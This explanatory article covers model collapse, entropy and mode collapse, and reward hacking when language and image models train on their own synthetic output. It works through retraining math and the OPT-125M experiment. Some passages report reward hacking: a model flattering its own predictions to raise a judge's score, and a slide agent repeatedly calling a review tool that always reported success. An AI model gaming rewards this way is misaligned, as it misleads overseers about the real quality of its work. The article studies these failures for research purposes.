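# Model collapse and reward hacking when AI systems are trained on synthetic data and self-play

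## How models are trained on model-generated data, and what collapse and reward hacking mean

Synthetic data is training data that a model produced, unlike real data, which comes from people or from measurements of the world. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use synthetic data at almost every training stage after the first: models write practice questions, answer them, and grade the answers. Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these later stages, that the leading models need synthetic data to reach their best performance. Synthetic data is cheap, and on many tasks a strong model now writes better answers than most paid writers. But it also makes each model depend on earlier ones, which can cause two problems.

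*Model collapse* is the degradation of models over generations of training on model-generated data. In each generation, a model produces data and a developer trains a model on it. *Reward hacking* occurs when a model trained to maximise a score learns to raise the score in ways that do not achieve the intended task, or that harm it. Either can occur without the other, since models can collapse even if nobody computes a score, and a model trained on questions that people wrote can hack a reward in its first training run.

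### Training, sampling and reward

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters over a huge body of text, much of it from the web, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The quantity it minimises is the loss

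$$L = -\sum_{t} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

*Perplexity* is the exponential of the average loss per token, which presents the same information in a more readable form. If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens of a short sentence, its perplexity on that sentence is 4, meaning it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, provided the text is real and the model did not train on it.

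A model writes by drawing one token from its distribution, appending it and repeating. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5, these become roughly 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, so the model draws the most likely token more often. *Entropy*, the sum of −p log₂ p over the options, measures this randomness. Here it falls from about 1.16 bits to 0.51.

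A pretrained model only continues text. In Lambert's example, a model given the question "What is the capital of France?" continues with more questions about capitals. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this by training the model on pairs of instructions and good responses, using the same loss as pretraining. These datasets once held around ten thousand human-written examples. Tülu 3, a model family with a fully public training recipe, used about a million, most of them synthetic.

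In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores on its own answers instead of copying example answers. It writes several answers to a prompt, an evaluator scores each one, and training then makes the higher-scoring answers more probable and the others less probable. The evaluator may be a *verifier*, a program that checks correctness, such as a compiler, a test suite or a proof checker. It may also be a reward model, usually trained on pairs of answers in which a person marked the better one, or another language model acting as judge. In each case the score is a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for the quality the developer wants.

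Because this kind of training can carry a model far from ordinary language, most implementations that learn from preferences subtract a penalty for drifting from a *reference model*, a frozen copy from an earlier stage:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, r the proxy reward, π the model in training and π_ref the reference model. The divergence D_KL is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over answers sampled from π. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and large when π gives high probability to answers that are very unlikely under π_ref. The number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised.

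This penalty is much better at discouraging strange answers than at preserving rare ones. Suppose the reference splits its probability evenly between two good answers and training moves all of it onto one. The divergence is log 2, or about 0.69, which is small given that the model has lost one of its two answers.

### Four loops

In the simplest loop nobody grades anything. A developer trains a model on real text, samples a new corpus from it, trains the next model on that corpus, and carries on. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write the training data at iteration t as a mixture,

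$$D_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,D_0 + \lambda_t\,p_{\theta_t},$$

where D_0 is the distribution of human data, p_θt the distribution of the current model's output, and λ_t the synthetic share. Take a thousand birdwatchers' notes, one of which mentions a hoopoe. A model that matched those frequencies exactly would still leave the hoopoe out of a thousand sampled notes with probability (1 − 1/1000)^1000, about 37%. If that happens, and the next model trains on the sample alone, then in this simple counting picture the hoopoe is gone for good. A low temperature makes the omission likelier.

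Real information enters this loop only through D_0, so what the developer does with old data matters a lot. With each generation, the developer can either discard all earlier data (*replacement*) or add the new data to it (*accumulation*), which keeps the real notes.

Filtering a model's outputs against known answers brings outside information into its training data. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, traces self-training for reasoning back to a method called STaR, which samples worked solutions, keeps those that reach the correct answer, fine-tunes the model on them, and repeats. For example, if the question is 17 × 24 and three of the model's eight solutions end in 408, the answer in the key, those three go into the training set. The outside information comes from the question and the key. Only the final answer is checked, so a solution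 with two errors that cancel also passes. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used a similar method for its reasoning model R1. According to Lambert, it sampled from the model late in reinforcement learning, filtered the samples, and fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems.

When there is no answer key, some researchers treat the most common answer among the model's samples as correct, so only the questions provide information from outside the model. If the other five solutions all ended in 398, they would treat 398 as the correct answer. An answer chosen this way is a *pseudo-label*, and a reward for agreeing with the model's other samples is a *self-consistency reward*.

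Even a vote makes little sense for many requests, such as a letter of complaint, because there is no single right way to write one. The usual method is to have people compare two drafts. In the third loop, a model makes the comparison instead. For example, the model in training writes one short letter and one long, warm letter, and a judge model, which may be given a list of written principles, picks the long one. The developer uses many such verdicts to train a reward model or to fine-tune the writer directly. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and a machine comparison less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while synthetic preference data has little noise but is biased. Bias is the bigger worry in a loop because noise tends to average out over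 many comparisons, while a consistent preference for long letters does not.

Real information enters this loop through the prompts, the written principles, and any human text and judgments used to train the judge. In the version called Self-Rewarding Language Models, which Chen and colleagues treat as the first widely noticed recursive training loop, one model is both the writer and the judge, and it changes in both roles from one round to the next.

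In proposer–solver self-play, a model also writes the questions. One role, the *proposer* (also called a challenger, questioner or conjecturer), writes tasks, and the other, the *solver*, attempts them. Two well-known systems, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, start from a single pretrained model and no human-written tasks. For example, the proposer writes a six-line Python function and an input, the solver predicts the output, and a Python interpreter runs the function to check the prediction. The solver earns reward for a correct prediction, and the proposer earns it for tasks at the edge of the solver's ability, which the solver gets right on some attempts and wrong on others. A designer may also add a *data gate*, a filter that controls which tasks may enter the training pool and is separate from the reward on them.

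The interpreter supplies real information here because its result does not depend on what either model predicted. Word problems in plain English have no interpreter to check them, so the loop has to rely on votes or judges. The only real information in the loop is then what the model learned in pretraining.

The four loops differ mostly in how trustworthy their evaluators are. Chen and colleagues rank proof checkers highest, followed by tests and other feedback from running code, then learned judges, and finally a model's own confidence or self-agreement. They report that loops with higher-ranked evaluators improve models more reliably, though they call this a qualitative pattern in the papers they surveyed, not a measured law.

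### Eight meanings of model collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, annotated 28 papers on model collapse by hand, among them the 2024 *Nature* paper that made the term famous. They found eight definitions in use, many of them only implicit in the results that a paper chose to report. (Their wider argument, that the worst outcomes depend on conditions unlike real pretraining, is a separate matter.)

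Three of the eight definitions of model collapse concern rising error. Error here means population risk, the model's expected loss over the whole distribution of real data, which researchers estimate on real examples kept out of training. The loosest popular definition is a *catastrophic increase* in this error, though papers often leave "catastrophic" undefined. The strictest is *any increase* over the error of a model trained on real data alone. The third is error that *grows without bound* over successive generations of models.

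Four more concern the distribution of the model's outputs. *Collapsing variance* means that diversity trends toward zero, until the model produces nearly the same thing every time. *Lost or entangled modes* means that clusters of the real data vanish from the output or blur into each other. *Lost tails* means that only the rare cases disappear. *Hallucinated data* means that the model produces output that the original distribution would never have contained.

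Under the remaining definition, collapse is a *change in the scaling law*, the predictable curve along which error normally falls as the training set grows. When the training set includes synthetic data, each further batch of data may reduce error less than the same amount of real data would have.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. A developer trains a model on birdwatchers' notes, then retrains it for twenty generations on a growing pool of real and generated notes, with the following results.

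| Measure | Generation 0 | Generation 5 | Generation 10 | Generation 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity on unseen real notes | 20.0 | 21.5 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| Species named in 10,000 generated notes | 400 | 290 | 240 | 240 |
| Share of generated notes on the ten commonest species | 60% | 63% | 64% | 64% |
| Generated notes describing a bird that does not exist | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whether the model has collapsed depends on the definition. It has if any increase in perplexity counts, but not if perplexity must grow without bound, because it levelled off at 22. Whether a 10% rise is catastrophic depends on a threshold that somebody would have to pick. The tails are clearly disappearing, since 160 species are gone, but the definitions based on collapsing variance and lost modes don't apply, because diversity stopped falling at generation 10 and all the common species remain. The definition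 based on hallucinated data doesn't apply either. The table lacks the data to test the scaling-law definition, which would require the developer to train each generation on several different amounts of data.

The first two rows can change so differently because perplexity is an average. If the loss triples on one note in a hundred and doesn't change on the other ninety-nine, the average loss rises by only 2%. A researcher who cares about rare species has to measure the error on them separately.

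Differing definitions of collapse have caused at least one dispute. Schaeffer and colleagues describe an experiment in which Sina Alemohammad's group retrained an image generator on a growing pool of real and synthetic pictures. Its error score doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off, which the group called collapse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same figure as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because they used the word to mean error that grows without bound. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that a model "collapsed" unless they know which measure degraded.

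### Mode collapse, entropy collapse and reward hacking

*Mode collapse* is an older term for the loss of whole clusters of output. One of the eight definitions covers mode collapse caused by synthetic data, but it can also occur without successive generations of models. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes how it arises within a single reinforcement learning run, when the model settles on a small region of outputs that score well. Checks on individual outputs miss it because each output is good on the measures in use, so detecting it requires looking at many outputs together.

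*Entropy collapse* is the loss of randomness in a model's outputs during reinforcement learning. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes entropy falling to a very low level as probability concentrates on a few tokens. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the entropy for a prompt x as −Σ π(y|x) log π(y|x), summed over possible answers y. Answers that score well become more probable, so they appear more often in the next batch of samples, and the next update strengthens them again. Eventually all eight samples for a question are the same and earn the same score, so an update that works by comparing samples has no differences to learn from.

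Models often lose modes and entropy together, but they can lose one without the other. A story-writing model that produces only detective stories, each with new wording and a new plot, has lost modes but kept a good deal of entropy. Chen and colleagues use the term "diversity collapse" for a narrowing of the *tasks* in self-play, where the proposer keeps writing the same few kinds of problem. Xie and Hu distinguish model collapse from two older problems that people sometimes confuse with it: catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites an old one, and data poisoning, in which an attacker deliberately plants bad examples.

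Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its score without getting closer to the intended goal, and it can happen without any loss of variety. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a model to predict how a software environment would respond to an agent's actions, with a model judge scoring the predictions. The developers found that the model could raise its scores by inserting phrases that praised its own prediction, without making the prediction more faithful. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) sorts such cases by what the model exploits, including surface features of an answer, the evaluator, and the surrounding environment.

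The typical sign of reward hacking is that the proxy reward keeps improving while performance on the intended task does not. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), an engineer's guide to failed training runs, mentions a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples, so the same measure improves on the training data and worsens on new data. In reward hacking, the model scores better on the proxy even with new prompts, but the proxy is the wrong thing to maximise.

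Reward hacking also has a formal definition. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) recounts that Joar Skalse and colleagues call a proxy *unhackable* if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. Almost no proxy meets this condition. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) cites their proof that one of the two rewards must be constant, though the result excludes proxies that rank every possible behaviour exactly as the true reward does. The theorem shows only that, among all possible behaviours, some change would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward, and whether training will find such a change is an empirical question.

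Reward hacking and mode collapse can occur in the same training run. In *Learning to Present* (2026), an agent that builds slide decks had a review tool that reported success regardless of the deck's state, and each successful step earned a small bonus. The agent ended up calling only that tool. The paper classes exploiting the tool as reward hacking and the narrowing to a single action as mode collapse. It was not model collapse in any of the eight senses, because the run involved no generations of retraining.

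### Evaluator contamination, and how the failures connect

All of this assumes that someone can tell when quality has dropped. *Evaluator contamination* is the loss of an evaluator's independence, either because it shares data, ancestry or errors with what it grades, or because test items leaked into training. In the second, simpler case, a model that has already seen the test items scores well even if the grading is perfect.

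For the first kind, *Preference Leakage* (2025) defines leakage in terms of three models. A generator writes synthetic data, a student trains on that data, and a judge scores the student. Leakage occurs when the judge scores the student too highly because the judge and the generator are related. Suppose a company fine-tunes a small model on a large model's answers, then has a newer version of the large model grade it. Some of the small model's score may come from its resemblance to the large model. The natural way to measure leakage is to subtract the score given by an unrelated judge of similar ability. Leakage is only a measurement error on its own, but it does damage when the developer trains on the score or uses it to choose which data to keep.

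Reward hacking and model collapse can reinforce each other. Suppose a judge model scores answers too highly when they begin with a certain stock opening. Training then makes the writer model use that opening more often, so its answers become more alike and reward hacking has lowered their entropy. When the developer samples the next generation's training data from this writer, the rarer ways of answering are already missing before retraining begins. If the next judge is also derived from that writer, it may treat the stock opening as ordinary good style, and the scores will then give a false impression of progress.

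When the reward is based on votes among a model's own samples, the model can hack it by losing entropy. If all eight samples agree, the model earns the full self-consistency reward whether or not the answer is right. Training data with thin tails can also affect the judge that grades answers. A judge trained on few unusual but correct answers may score such answers too low, and a filter that uses its scores will then thin the tails further.

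## Mathematical results on repeated retraining without a filter

When nobody grades or filters the generated data, the retraining loop is simple enough to calculate exactly. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) traces model collapse to three sources of error. A finite sample leaves some things out. The model may be unable to match its data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two clusters. The fitting procedure may also be imperfect, so that it settles on the wrong distribution even with unlimited data.

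They treat finite sampling as the main source of error. Limited expressive power alone causes error only once, because the first bell curve blurs the two clusters together but the second can match the first exactly. Errors from imperfect fitting can compound across generations. In the paper's supplement, they analyse an estimator with built-in smoothing, which describes the data with fewer components in each generation even with infinite samples.

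### Resampling a finite list

Take a model that does nothing but record frequencies. It draws n samples, and the next model uses the frequencies in that sample as its probabilities. An item of probability q is missing from the sample with probability

$$(1-q)^n \approx e^{-qn},$$

which gives the 37% of the hoopoe example. Since a missing item can never return, the chance that the hoopoe has gone rises to 53% after two generations, 73% after five and 84% after ten. An item that makes up ten notes in a thousand has an 18% chance of being gone by the tenth generation.

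If the process runs for long enough, only one item is left. An item's expected count in the next sample equals its count in the present one, which makes the count a *martingale*. The count fluctuates until it reaches zero or n, and then stays there. Because the item's expected share remains at its initial value q, the probability that it is the last item left is also q. Shumailov and colleagues' statement that the probability of losing an item is 1 − q therefore refers to eventual loss, not loss in one generation. An item that makes up 30% of the data has a 70% chance of eventually being lost.

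Total collapse takes a very long time. For n notes, the chance that two randomly drawn notes differ shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/n per generation, so it halves about every 0.69n generations, or about 690 generations for a thousand notes and 690,000 for a million. No developer will retrain a model that often, so losing the tail within a few generations is the more practical worry.

A language model also differs from a frequency table in that it gives every token some probability and generalises. A model trained on no hoopoe notes might still write one if it has learned the word and what birdwatchers' notes look like. Shumailov and colleagues extend their argument to any model on a computer, reasoning that its parameters can take only finitely many values. But that extension requires that the process can get stuck only in fully collapsed models, and it gives no estimate of how long the process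 takes.

### The Gaussian case

Now suppose that the data follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Each generation estimates both from n samples and passes on n new samples from the fitted curve. With the usual unbiased estimates, the recursion is

$$\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + \frac{\sigma_t}{\sqrt{n}}\,Z_t, \qquad \sigma_{t+1}^2 = \sigma_t^2\,S_t,$$

where Z_t is a standard normal variable and S_t is a random factor whose average is exactly 1. (It is a chi-squared variable with n − 1 degrees of freedom, divided by n − 1.)

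A product of factors that average 1 can still shrink. For example, if each factor is 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, one of each multiplies to 0.75. Here the average of log S_t is slightly negative, about −1/(n − 1). With 100 samples a generation, the typical variance falls to about 0.36 of the original after 100 generations and to about 0.006 after 500. The *expected* variance never changes, because a few runs end up with very large variances. After 500 generations, roughly 6% of runs still have more variance than they started with. Ordinary maximum likelihood estimates the variance by dividing by n instead of n − 1, which makes the typical variance shrink about twice as fast.

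Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance goes to zero with probability 1, and also that the expected squared distance from the original distribution goes to infinity. The second statement is about the mean, which takes a random step in each generation, so that

$$\mathbb{E}\,(\mu_t-\mu)^2 = \frac{t\,\sigma^2}{n}.$$

In almost every run, the steps of the mean shrink along with σ_t, so the model collapses to a narrow spike that comes to rest instead of drifting to infinity. For large n, half of all runs stop within about 0.8 original standard deviations of the true mean. The average diverges because of the rare runs whose variance has grown large.

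A developer could in principle keep the random walk from drifting without bound by drawing more samples in each generation. The total variance stays finite if the sum of 1/n_t is finite, where n_t is the sample size in generation t. This requires sample sizes to grow faster than linearly. Even that may not be enough if the errors are also biased in the same direction every generation. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) gives an example with a bias of size 1/√n_t, in which growth like t^(1+s) is too slow for s between 0 and 1, while t^(2+s) suffices for any positive s. Even at a quadratic rate, generation 100 would need 10,000 times as many samples as the first.

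### What changes when old data stay in the pool

To see how accumulation differs from replacement, fix the variance at σ² and let each generation estimate only the mean. With t batches already in the pool, a new batch makes up just 1/(t + 1) of the total, so its random error moves the estimate by only that fraction:

$$\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + \frac{\sigma}{(t+1)\sqrt{n}}\,Z_t.$$

The expected squared error after t generations is then

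$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots+\frac1{t^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The table below gives the expected squared errors for n = 100 and σ = 1. The last column is for a model trained only on real samples, as many as the accumulated pool holds.

| Generation | Replacement | Accumulation | All real, same amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
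| 10 | 0.100 | 0.0155 | 0.0010 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.0163 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.0164 | 0.00001 |

Accumulation stops the error from growing without bound, but the added synthetic data does not improve the model. Generation 100 trains on 10,000 samples and does worse than generation 1 did on 100 real ones. The model has therefore collapsed under the definition based on scaling laws, but not under the one based on unbounded error.

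Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same contrast for linear regression in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), building on the analysis of replacement in *Model Collapse Demystified* by Elvis Dohmatob, Yunzhen Feng and Julia Kempe. Here the model predicts a number from d features, and each generation's model supplies the labels for the next, with fresh noise of variance σ². For uncorrelated features of equal variance and no regularisation, the test error after t generations is

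$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1}\times t \quad\text{under replacement, and at most}\quad \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1}\times\frac{\pi^2}{6} \quad\text{under accumulation.}$$

With 10 features and 100 samples, the error after twenty generations is about 2.2σ² when new data replace the old, compared with 0.18σ² when data accumulate. Only the labels are synthetic in this setting, so the inputs can never lose their rare cases. The results therefore leave out a risk that matters for text, where a language model generates the whole document and rare cases can disappear.

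Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, cover models that generate all of their data. They study maximum likelihood, the method behind the pretraining loss, with n new samples added to the pool in each generation. Their theorem has four main conditions:

- different parameter values give different distributions;
- the set of possible outputs is the same for all parameter values;
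- the log-probabilities change smoothly with the parameters near the truth;
- the data carry some information about every direction in which the parameters could move.

Under these conditions, with high probability, the parameters after T generations are within a constant times √(log d / n) of their true values, where d is now the number of parameters and n is the batch size. The bound does not grow with T, even though the share of real data in the pool shrinks towards zero. The batch size has to grow only like a power of log T.

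They also show that something like these conditions is necessary. In one construction, the true distribution is uniform between 0 and 1. The model family can also put a little probability between 2 and 3, part of it in a spike that becomes extremely narrow as its weight increases. The model fitted to n real samples is excellent, misplacing only about 1/n of the probability. But in about one run in five, at least one of the next n samples lands between 2 and 3. Maximum likelihood then puts the spike exactly on that stray point, because a very narrow spike gives it an enormous density. The second model is therefore badly wrong, even though all the real data are still in the pool. A second construction uses the same model family for every sample size, and the number of generations before collapse can grow as slowly as log log n.

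Both families are artificial. They work as counterexamples because a tiny change in the parameters produces a completely different distribution, and Barzilai and Shamir doubt that a counterexample is possible without this property. They consider their conditions roughly true of neural networks, which give every output non-zero probability and which developers usually train with penalties that favour smoothness. The fourth condition is harder to accept for large networks, because their parameters can move in many directions with almost no effect on the output, and the theorem's constants get worse as the information in the weakest direction approaches zero. The theorem therefore makes it plausible that accumulation protects a language model, but it doesn't give usable numbers for one.

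### Synthetic data and scaling laws

Bounded error may still be a serious problem. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) studied how the scaling law changes as a developer adds more synthetic data. Suppose that the item of rank i has a probability proportional to i^(−β), with β above 1, a pattern that word frequencies roughly follow. After T real samples, a learner that only memorises what it has seen will know the items up to a rank of about T^(1/β). Its error is the total probability of all rarer items, about T^(−c) with c = (β − 1)/β.

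Now train the learner on the output of a model that itself saw only T₀ real samples. Nothing beyond a rank of about T₀^(1/β) ever appears, so the error is roughly

$$T^{-c} + T_0^{-c}.$$

Only the first term falls as the dataset grows. With β = 2 and T₀ = 10,000, and ignoring constants, a million real samples give an error of 0.001 and a million synthetic ones give 0.011. Ten times more synthetic data would barely reduce that error. Cutting off unlikely outputs when sampling has the same effect as a smaller T₀.

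Mixing in real data eventually lets the error fall again, because the real samples bring back the rare items. This takes a large number of real samples. If 1% of the data are real, a dataset of a million samples holds only 10,000 real ones, no more than the first model had, so the error starts to fall again only when the dataset is well over a million samples. A memorising learner is a crude model of a language model, which can infer things it never saw, but memorising is a fair description of how a language model learns isolated facts, such as the birth year of a minor poet.

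### One real data point per generation

A developer might instead discard old data but add a little new real data each time. Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, work out how little is enough for *exponential families*, distributions of the form

$$f(s\mid\theta) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\exp\Big(\sum_a \theta_a\,\phi_a(s)\Big),$$

where the functions φ_a measure features of the data, the parameters θ_a weight them and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Coin flips and the Poisson distribution are examples. The final version appeared in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026.

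Maximum likelihood chooses θ so that the model's average for each φ_a equals the average in the sample. With purely synthetic data these averages are martingales, so if they are bounded they end up stuck, as in the finite list. The expected entropy also falls faster in models with more parameters. But suppose that each generation trains on n generated points and m newly drawn real ones. For large n, the parameters no longer get stuck but settle into a long-run distribution

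$$p(\theta) \propto \exp\big(-2m\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,f_\theta)\big),$$

where q is the real distribution. If this can be normalised, the model does not collapse, and in several examples m = 1 is enough.

The number of generated points, n, does not appear in the formula. The random drift per generation has a variance proportional to 1/n, and the pull of the real data is proportional to m/n, so n affects the speed of the process but not its long-run result. This is surprising because one point among a million usually has almost no effect on an estimate.

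A coin example shows how weak the protection is. If the true probability of heads is q, the formula gives the model's estimate a long-run variance of q(1 − q)/(2m + 1). With one real flip of a fair coin per generation, the estimate is spread uniformly between 0 and 1. It never gets stuck, but it is as likely to be near 3% as near 50%. With 100 real flips per generation, the standard deviation falls to 3.5 percentage points. The protection is much weaker for rare items. If hoopoes make up one note in a thousand and each generation trains on one real note, then for very large n the model gives hoopoes a probability below one in a million about 97% of the time.

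One outside data point prevents collapse only in the sense that the model does not freeze, and the point must be included in every retraining. King's College London announced in *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) that one outside point prevents collapse in all cases, but in the paper, the outcome depends on the model, the real distribution and any prior. A prior, or equivalently a regularisation penalty, prevented collapse on its own in a model of interacting magnetic spins, but an exponential prior did not do so for the Poisson distribution. Foffano, in an article also titled *Lost in Retraining*, notes that exponential families differ from realistic neural networks. Jangjoo and colleagues also identify this difference. Their derivation assumes that the data far outnumber the parameters and that every parameter direction matters, and neither assumption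 is safe for a large network.

### Fresh data in diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate most AI images, start from random noise and remove it step by step. At each step, a neural network estimates which direction leads towards more probable images. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) studies a retraining loop in which a share α of each generation's training data is fresh real data and the rest comes from the current model.

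Mixing in the fresh data multiplies the model's distance from the truth, measured by the χ² divergence, by (1 − α)². An error made k generations ago therefore shrinks to (1 − α)^(2k) of its original size. After five generations, about 35% of an error remains with 10% fresh data, and about 0.1% with 50%. The result holds only if the errors of successive generations are small and shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. If every generation keeps making errors above some fixed size, the distance from the truth cannot fall to zero. The number of samples needed to keep errors small can also grow exponentially with the dimension of the data, although images may require fewer samples than this worst case.

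In a follow-up, *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026), the same three authors show that the loop drifts even when the network learns perfectly. Developers stop the noise removal slightly early, at a time t₀ above zero, because the last steps are numerically unstable. Each generation therefore keeps a trace of noise, and the next one learns it as if it were part of the data. The loop converges to

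$$p_\infty = \alpha\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(1-\alpha)^k\,U_{(k+1)t_0}\,p_{\text{data}},$$

where U_t stands for blurring the data by an amount t. Most of the output is lightly blurred and a shrinking part is heavily blurred.

For example, take two clusters centred at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Blurring merges them once t passes about 1.56. If t₀ is 0.1 and 10% of the data are fresh, about a fifth of the output in the limit comes from components in which the clusters have merged. At 50% fresh data, this share is negligible. This example uses a t₀ of 0.1 to make the effect visible; at 0.001, merging would take more than 1,500 generations. As α goes to zero, the model's output becomes pure Gaussian noise instead of a single repeated image, so collapse does not always mean vanishing variance. Fine detail disappears first in either case. Shrinking t₀ towards zero over the generations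 removes the compounding, at least in the idealised version without other errors.

### Networks of models

Developers also train on the output of other companies' models. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, draw this as a network, with an arrow from each model to every model that trains on its output. A source that never changes, whether a supply of real data or a frozen model, has no incoming arrows. They define collapse as an error that becomes arbitrarily large compared with that of a model trained on the same amount of real data.

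For linear regression and a broad class of other estimators, including maximum likelihood, the arrows alone determine which models collapse. A model collapses if no chain of arrows leads to it from a fixed source, and so does every model downstream of it. Every other model's error stays under control, even if the model never trains directly on real data. A small model that trains only on a frozen large model's answers therefore does not collapse, though it inherits any errors the large one has.

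A model's error can grow without limit even when most of its training data are real. Suppose 90% of the data are real and 10% come from another model that retrains only on its own output. The other model's squared error grows in proportion to the number of retraining rounds, t. A 10% weight passes on 1% of that squared error, so the first model's squared error also grows in proportion to t, but a hundred times more slowly.

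The theorem assumes that every arrow carries at least a fixed share of the data in every round, that all models have the same target, and that each round uses only newly generated data. The last assumption often fails in practice because developers keep their old human text, and probably no major language model is trained without any human text. The result is more relevant to a small group of specialised models that train on one another's output, such as artificial medical records.

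### When the model does not sample faithfully

Most of these calculations assume that a model samples from exactly the distribution it has learned, and the martingale argument depends on this assumption. However, language models often sample at a temperature below 1. For a bell curve, a temperature of 0.9 multiplies the variance by 0.9, and under replacement this happens in every generation. The variance drops below 1% of the original after 44 generations, however large the samples are.

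Accumulating data slows this loss but does not stop it. In the same Gaussian example with very large samples, the variance after 100 generations is still about 66% of the original, but it continues to fall, roughly in proportion to t^(−0.1), because each new batch is narrower than the pool and the real data make up a shrinking share of it. Keeping the share of real data constant stops the loss, with the variance levelling off at about 53% of the original if each generation uses 10% real data and takes the rest from the latest model, and at about 91% if half the data are real. The π²/6 bound applies to random errors, which tend to cancel, so it does not limit the effect of a bias that every generation repeats.

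## Experiments that retrain models over several generations

In retraining experiments, researchers train successive generations of neural networks using output from earlier generations, and test each one on the same real data. They control each generation's training data, so they can compare runs that differ only in that data and measure its effect, which a survey of the web cannot do. Each generation requires another training run, which limits the scale of the experiments. The language models have between 9 million and 7 billion parameters, and most runs stop by the tenth generation.

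### The OPT-125M experiment

In the best-known experiment, from the 2024 *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125M, a 125-million-parameter language model from Meta, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. This lowered its perplexity on unseen articles from 115 to 34. They then cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens, and fine-tuned the next generation on the continuations. A perfect model would have reproduced WikiText-2 exactly, since the true continuation of each block is the next block. They repeated this process through generation 9 and ran the whole experiment five times with different random seeds.

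In one version, later generations saw no real text and trained for five epochs (passes over the data). The paper reports that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, which would put the worst generations at roughly 54 to 62. In the other version, each generation's data included a random 10% of the original text, and the plotted perplexities stay between about 32 and 42. The models got worse in both versions, but even those trained without real text remained far better than the untuned model, which had a perplexity of 115. Models in the second version also trained for ten epochs, so the real text may not fully explain their smaller decline.

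Shumailov and colleagues also used the first fine-tuned model, which was trained on real articles, to measure the perplexity of text that later generations wrote. A low perplexity means that the model assigns a passage a high probability. Over the generations, more and more passages had very low perplexity, but a few had far higher perplexity than anything the first model had written.

One would expect the first trend from *beam search*, the method that chose the continuations. At each step, the program extends five partial continuations and keeps the five results with the highest total probability. Random sampling would pick a word with a probability of 20% one time in five, but beam search almost always drops it if a more likely continuation exists. The next generation is therefore trained on fewer unlikely words than the last one would have predicted, and beam search then removes more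 of them.

The strange passages come from accumulated errors. A later model learns its predecessor's mistakes as if they were ordinary text and adds some of its own. The first model was not trained on those mistakes, so it assigns a low probability to the resulting text. Given a passage about medieval church towers, generation 0 continued with churches in the Revival style. Generation 5 listed languages, and generation 9 listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

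Beam search is known for repetitive text like this, so the repetition might have caused the decline. To test this, Shumailov and colleagues penalised repeated phrases during generation. Perplexity then doubled compared with the original setup. This makes repetition an unlikely cause, but it doesn't rule out beam search, because the penalty distorts the data in another way by forcing the model to choose less probable continuations. Plain random sampling would have been a better control.

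Other features of the design probably made the decline milder. Every generation started from a model pretrained on a large amount of human text, and the real blocks served as prompts. The researchers also chose which model to build on by its performance on real validation text. A loop with no access to real text could do worse.

### Image generators and the dispute over them

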